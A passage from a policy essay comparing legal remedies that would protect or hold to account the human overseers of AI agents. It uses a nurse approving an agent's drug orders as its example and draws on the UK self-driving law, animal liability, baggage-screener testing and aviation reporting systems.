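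Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, describes the company as directly liable for driving offences, but in practice the Act relies mostly on regulatory penalties. The regulator can order the company to fix a problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company can also commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

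The user-in-charge still has several duties:

- They must be fit and licensed to drive.
- They remain responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance and the condition of the car.
- They must take over when the car properly asks them to. The car has to give them enough time, and their immunity ends when that time runs out.

Even then, the car must be able to respond safely if the user doesn't. Singapore's framework makes a similar recommendation for AI agents when they can't reach a supervisor.

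The Act would do little for most overseers, however, because a car counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it or the road in order to intervene immediately. Uber's safety driver and the Tesla driver in *Benavides* were both supposed to be watching the road, so neither would have had immunity. By the same logic, if a nurse has to check an agent's orders, the agent is not autonomous enough to relieve the nurse of responsibility.

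The scheme is also not fully in force. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, drivers cannot yet rely on the immunity. Interface acknowledges that there is little evidence of how well the scheme will protect users or compensate victims.

Interface nevertheless proposes a similar principle for AI agents. It sorts them into five levels of autonomy, based on how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and which outside systems they can reach. Liability would stay largely with the user at the lower levels and shift towards the companies that built the agent as its autonomy increased. Interface counts both the maker of the underlying model and the supplier of the software around it among those companies. Courts could use the levels to decide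 how much care each party owed, and lawmakers might consider strict liability for the most autonomous agents.

The boundary is not settled. Interface says in its summary that responsibility begins to shift at level 3, but later it groups level 3 with the agents whose users are more clearly in charge. It also acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test of an agent's autonomy in real use.

A greater difficulty is that a provider might lower its agent's level just by adding an approval button. Interface hopes that liability will encourage developers to choose agents with "explicit control points", such as user approval for payments. If a tired nurse approves nearly everything, the button moves liability back to the nurse without giving them much control. Levels based on effective control would avoid this, but someone would have to measure how often people catch errors.

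Interface also worries that users would deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if they thought they were "off the hook", so it wants users to keep a duty to choose agents carefully and oversee them. That duty is sensible for a hospital, which decides whether to buy the agent, but a nurse usually has no say in that decision. Interface's category of "user" covers both, and a law based on its proposal would need to separate them.

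### Treating an agent like an animal

Other writers have looked to animal law, which has long dealt with creatures that act on their own but cannot answer for what they do. Enrique Schaerer and colleagues proposed this model for robots in 2009. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the harm it does. The keeper of an ordinary dog is strictly liable only in narrower circumstances, and generally only if they knew about the characteristic that led to the harm. Many American states have a similar rule for dogs, though others make owners liable even for a first bite.

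If this rule applied to agents, the hospital would be the keeper. It might be strictly liable from the start for an agent that can send drug orders without approval. For an agent that reorders bandages, it might be strictly liable only after learning that the agent tended to order the wrong things. The patient would not have to prove that the nurse had been careless, so the patient's lawyer would have less reason to focus on the nurse.

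The comparison is weaker for the provider. Unlike a breeder, who cannot change the behaviour of every dog they have sold, a provider can update its agent in fifty hospitals overnight and may hear about failures that no single hospital knows of. A rule that covered only the keeper would therefore leave out a party with a great deal of control. English law also counts anyone who possesses an animal as its keeper, so a law on agents would have to make clear that a nurse operating one for a hospital is not its keeper.

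### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Liability rules determine who pays after a failure. Another approach is to require a company to show that an overseer can do the job before relying on them. Green proposed this for governments. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight worked. The public could then review the decision.

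Gaube and colleagues suggest judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person at a screen is not enough. They also divide oversight into layers. A radiologist might correct a single AI report, a developer might watch for declining accuracy over many cases, and a compliance officer might order retraining. This division makes it harder to blame the radiologist for a decline that only the developer could see.

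Airports already test their baggage screeners during normal work. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. A hospital could similarly test its overseers with fake dangerous orders that never reach the pharmacy.

Suppose a regulator wanted to be 95 per cent confident that a team of nurses catches at least 90 per cent of dangerous orders. If the true rate were exactly 90 per cent, the chance of catching 29 planted orders in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7 per cent, so catching all 29 would be enough to pass. If the regulator allowed one miss, the hospital would need to plant 46 orders. Some of them should arrive late in a shift, when people are tired.

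The halt button needs testing too. If the agent sends an order every six seconds and takes 30 seconds to stop, about five more orders will go out after the nurse presses the button. The hospital should know this before it claims the nurse can stop the agent.

Workload limits also have a precedent. After newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked laboratory technicians were missing cervical cancers, Congress tightened the rules for laboratories. An American technician may now examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes for each. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each technician, based on performance, and review it every six months. Under a similar rule, the hospital's agent could slow down automatically once the nurse reached the limit.

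Good records would make it easier to judge the nurse fairly afterwards. Most logs show who approved an order. They should also show what was on the screen, how long it stayed there, how many orders were waiting and who had configured the alerts. But an employer could use such detailed records to watch the nurse all day, so the rules would have to limit their use. The rules would also have to limit the use of planted test results. After a poor result, the hospital should first add staff, slow the agent or improve the display.

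The strongest objection is that tests can give false confidence. People may learn to recognise planted errors, and a new version of the agent may fail in ways the tests don't cover. It would help to repeat the tests after every major update and to base some of them on real mistakes. Testing and workload limits also cost money, and they could delay an agent that would have prevented more harm than it caused. A hospital that can show its agent is safe without a nurse's checks should not have to delay using it, but it should then stop relying on the nurse when something goes wrong.

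### Reporting mistakes without fear of punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded by creating a national reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes the names from reports before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

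A 2014 EU regulation on aviation reporting sets a similar rule for employers. An airline may not punish staff because of what they reported, unless they engaged in wilful misconduct or severely disregarded an obvious risk. People in aviation call this a "just culture", which is more accurate than "blame-free". The rule should protect a controller who misheard a call sign while handling too many planes, but not one who turned off the radio to sleep.

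Overseers of AI agents often see near misses before anyone else. If the nurse could report almost approving a dangerous order, the hospital might fix the display before a patient was hurt, and the provider could warn other hospitals. A nurse who expected a reprimand would have reason to keep quiet.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has asked who gets to decide where honest error ends and gross negligence begins. If the employer decides, it may find gross negligence whenever that suits it. An independent panel that includes people who do the same job would be fairer but slower, and it might be too lenient towards colleagues.

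A company's internal reporting system also cannot bind a prosecutor. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, took the wrong drug from an automated medicine cabinet after overriding its usual safeguards, and her patient died. She reported the mistake promptly, but in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and neglect, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She had missed several warnings, so reasonable people may disagree about whether the verdict was fair. But the case gave other nurses reason to doubt that reporting a mistake would keep them safe, and the American Nurses Association warned that prosecuting such errors could discourage others from reporting their mistakes.

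### One wrong order under each remedy

Suppose the hospital's agent orders amoxicillin for a patient who is allergic to penicillin. A warning appears on a second screen for three seconds. The agent could have held the order automatically, but the hospital had turned that setting off to save time. The agent's provider knew from other hospitals that nurses often missed the warning, but had not improved it. A nurse ten hours into a shift approves the order, and the patient suffers lasting injury.

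| Remedy | Who would answer | What the nurse might still face |
|---|---|---|
| Job protection like Article 10 | The hospital and provider, under existing law | Possibly discipline, since it is unclear whether honest mistakes count |
| Immunity like the UK Act's | No change, because an agent that needs monitoring would not qualify | Discipline, a lawsuit or, at worst, prosecution |
| Interface's levels of autonomy | Provider and "user", in shares that depend on the agent's level | A share of the user's liability, unless the law separates nurse from hospital |
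| The keeper rule for animals | The hospital, without proof of carelessness if it knew of the danger | A claim based on the nurse's own carelessness |
| Tested oversight | The hospital for relying on an unproven check, and the provider for the poor warning | Blame only for a lapse that the tests showed most nurses would avoid |
| Protected reporting | The hospital, for investigating and fixing the cause | No discipline after a prompt report, unless the nurse was grossly negligent |

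In the EU, the patient might already recover the full loss from the provider under the Product Liability Directive, but the nurse could still lose a job or a licence. Tested oversight addresses the cause of the injury most directly, because a hospital that had planted a few dozen bad orders would probably have found that its nurses missed the warning. With job protection and a reporting system as well, the nurse would still have to explain the approval but would not be held responsible for the three-second alert.

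If the nurse, rather than the hospital, had turned off the automatic hold, knowing it was there to catch allergies, the nurse would have had effective control and given it up. Discipline would be fair under any of these remedies, and the exception for gross negligence might well apply.

### Would protected overseers take less care?

Removing all accountability could make overseers worse at their jobs. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people use an automated aid in a simulated flying task. Those who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid.

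However, the participants expected only to have to explain themselves, not to face a lawsuit or dismissal. The experiment therefore supports asking overseers to justify their decisions more than it supports punishing them for a bad result. Punishment can also push overseers towards the wrong decision if agreeing with the machine looks safer in court, as the experiments on medical advice suggest it can.

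Fear of punishment works better against deliberate choices, such as muting an alert, than against fatigue. All the forms of protection described here still allow punishment for at least some of those choices. A hospital could keep most of the benefit of accountability by asking the nurse each week to explain a few randomly chosen approvals and a few randomly chosen refusals, whether or not anything had gone wrong.
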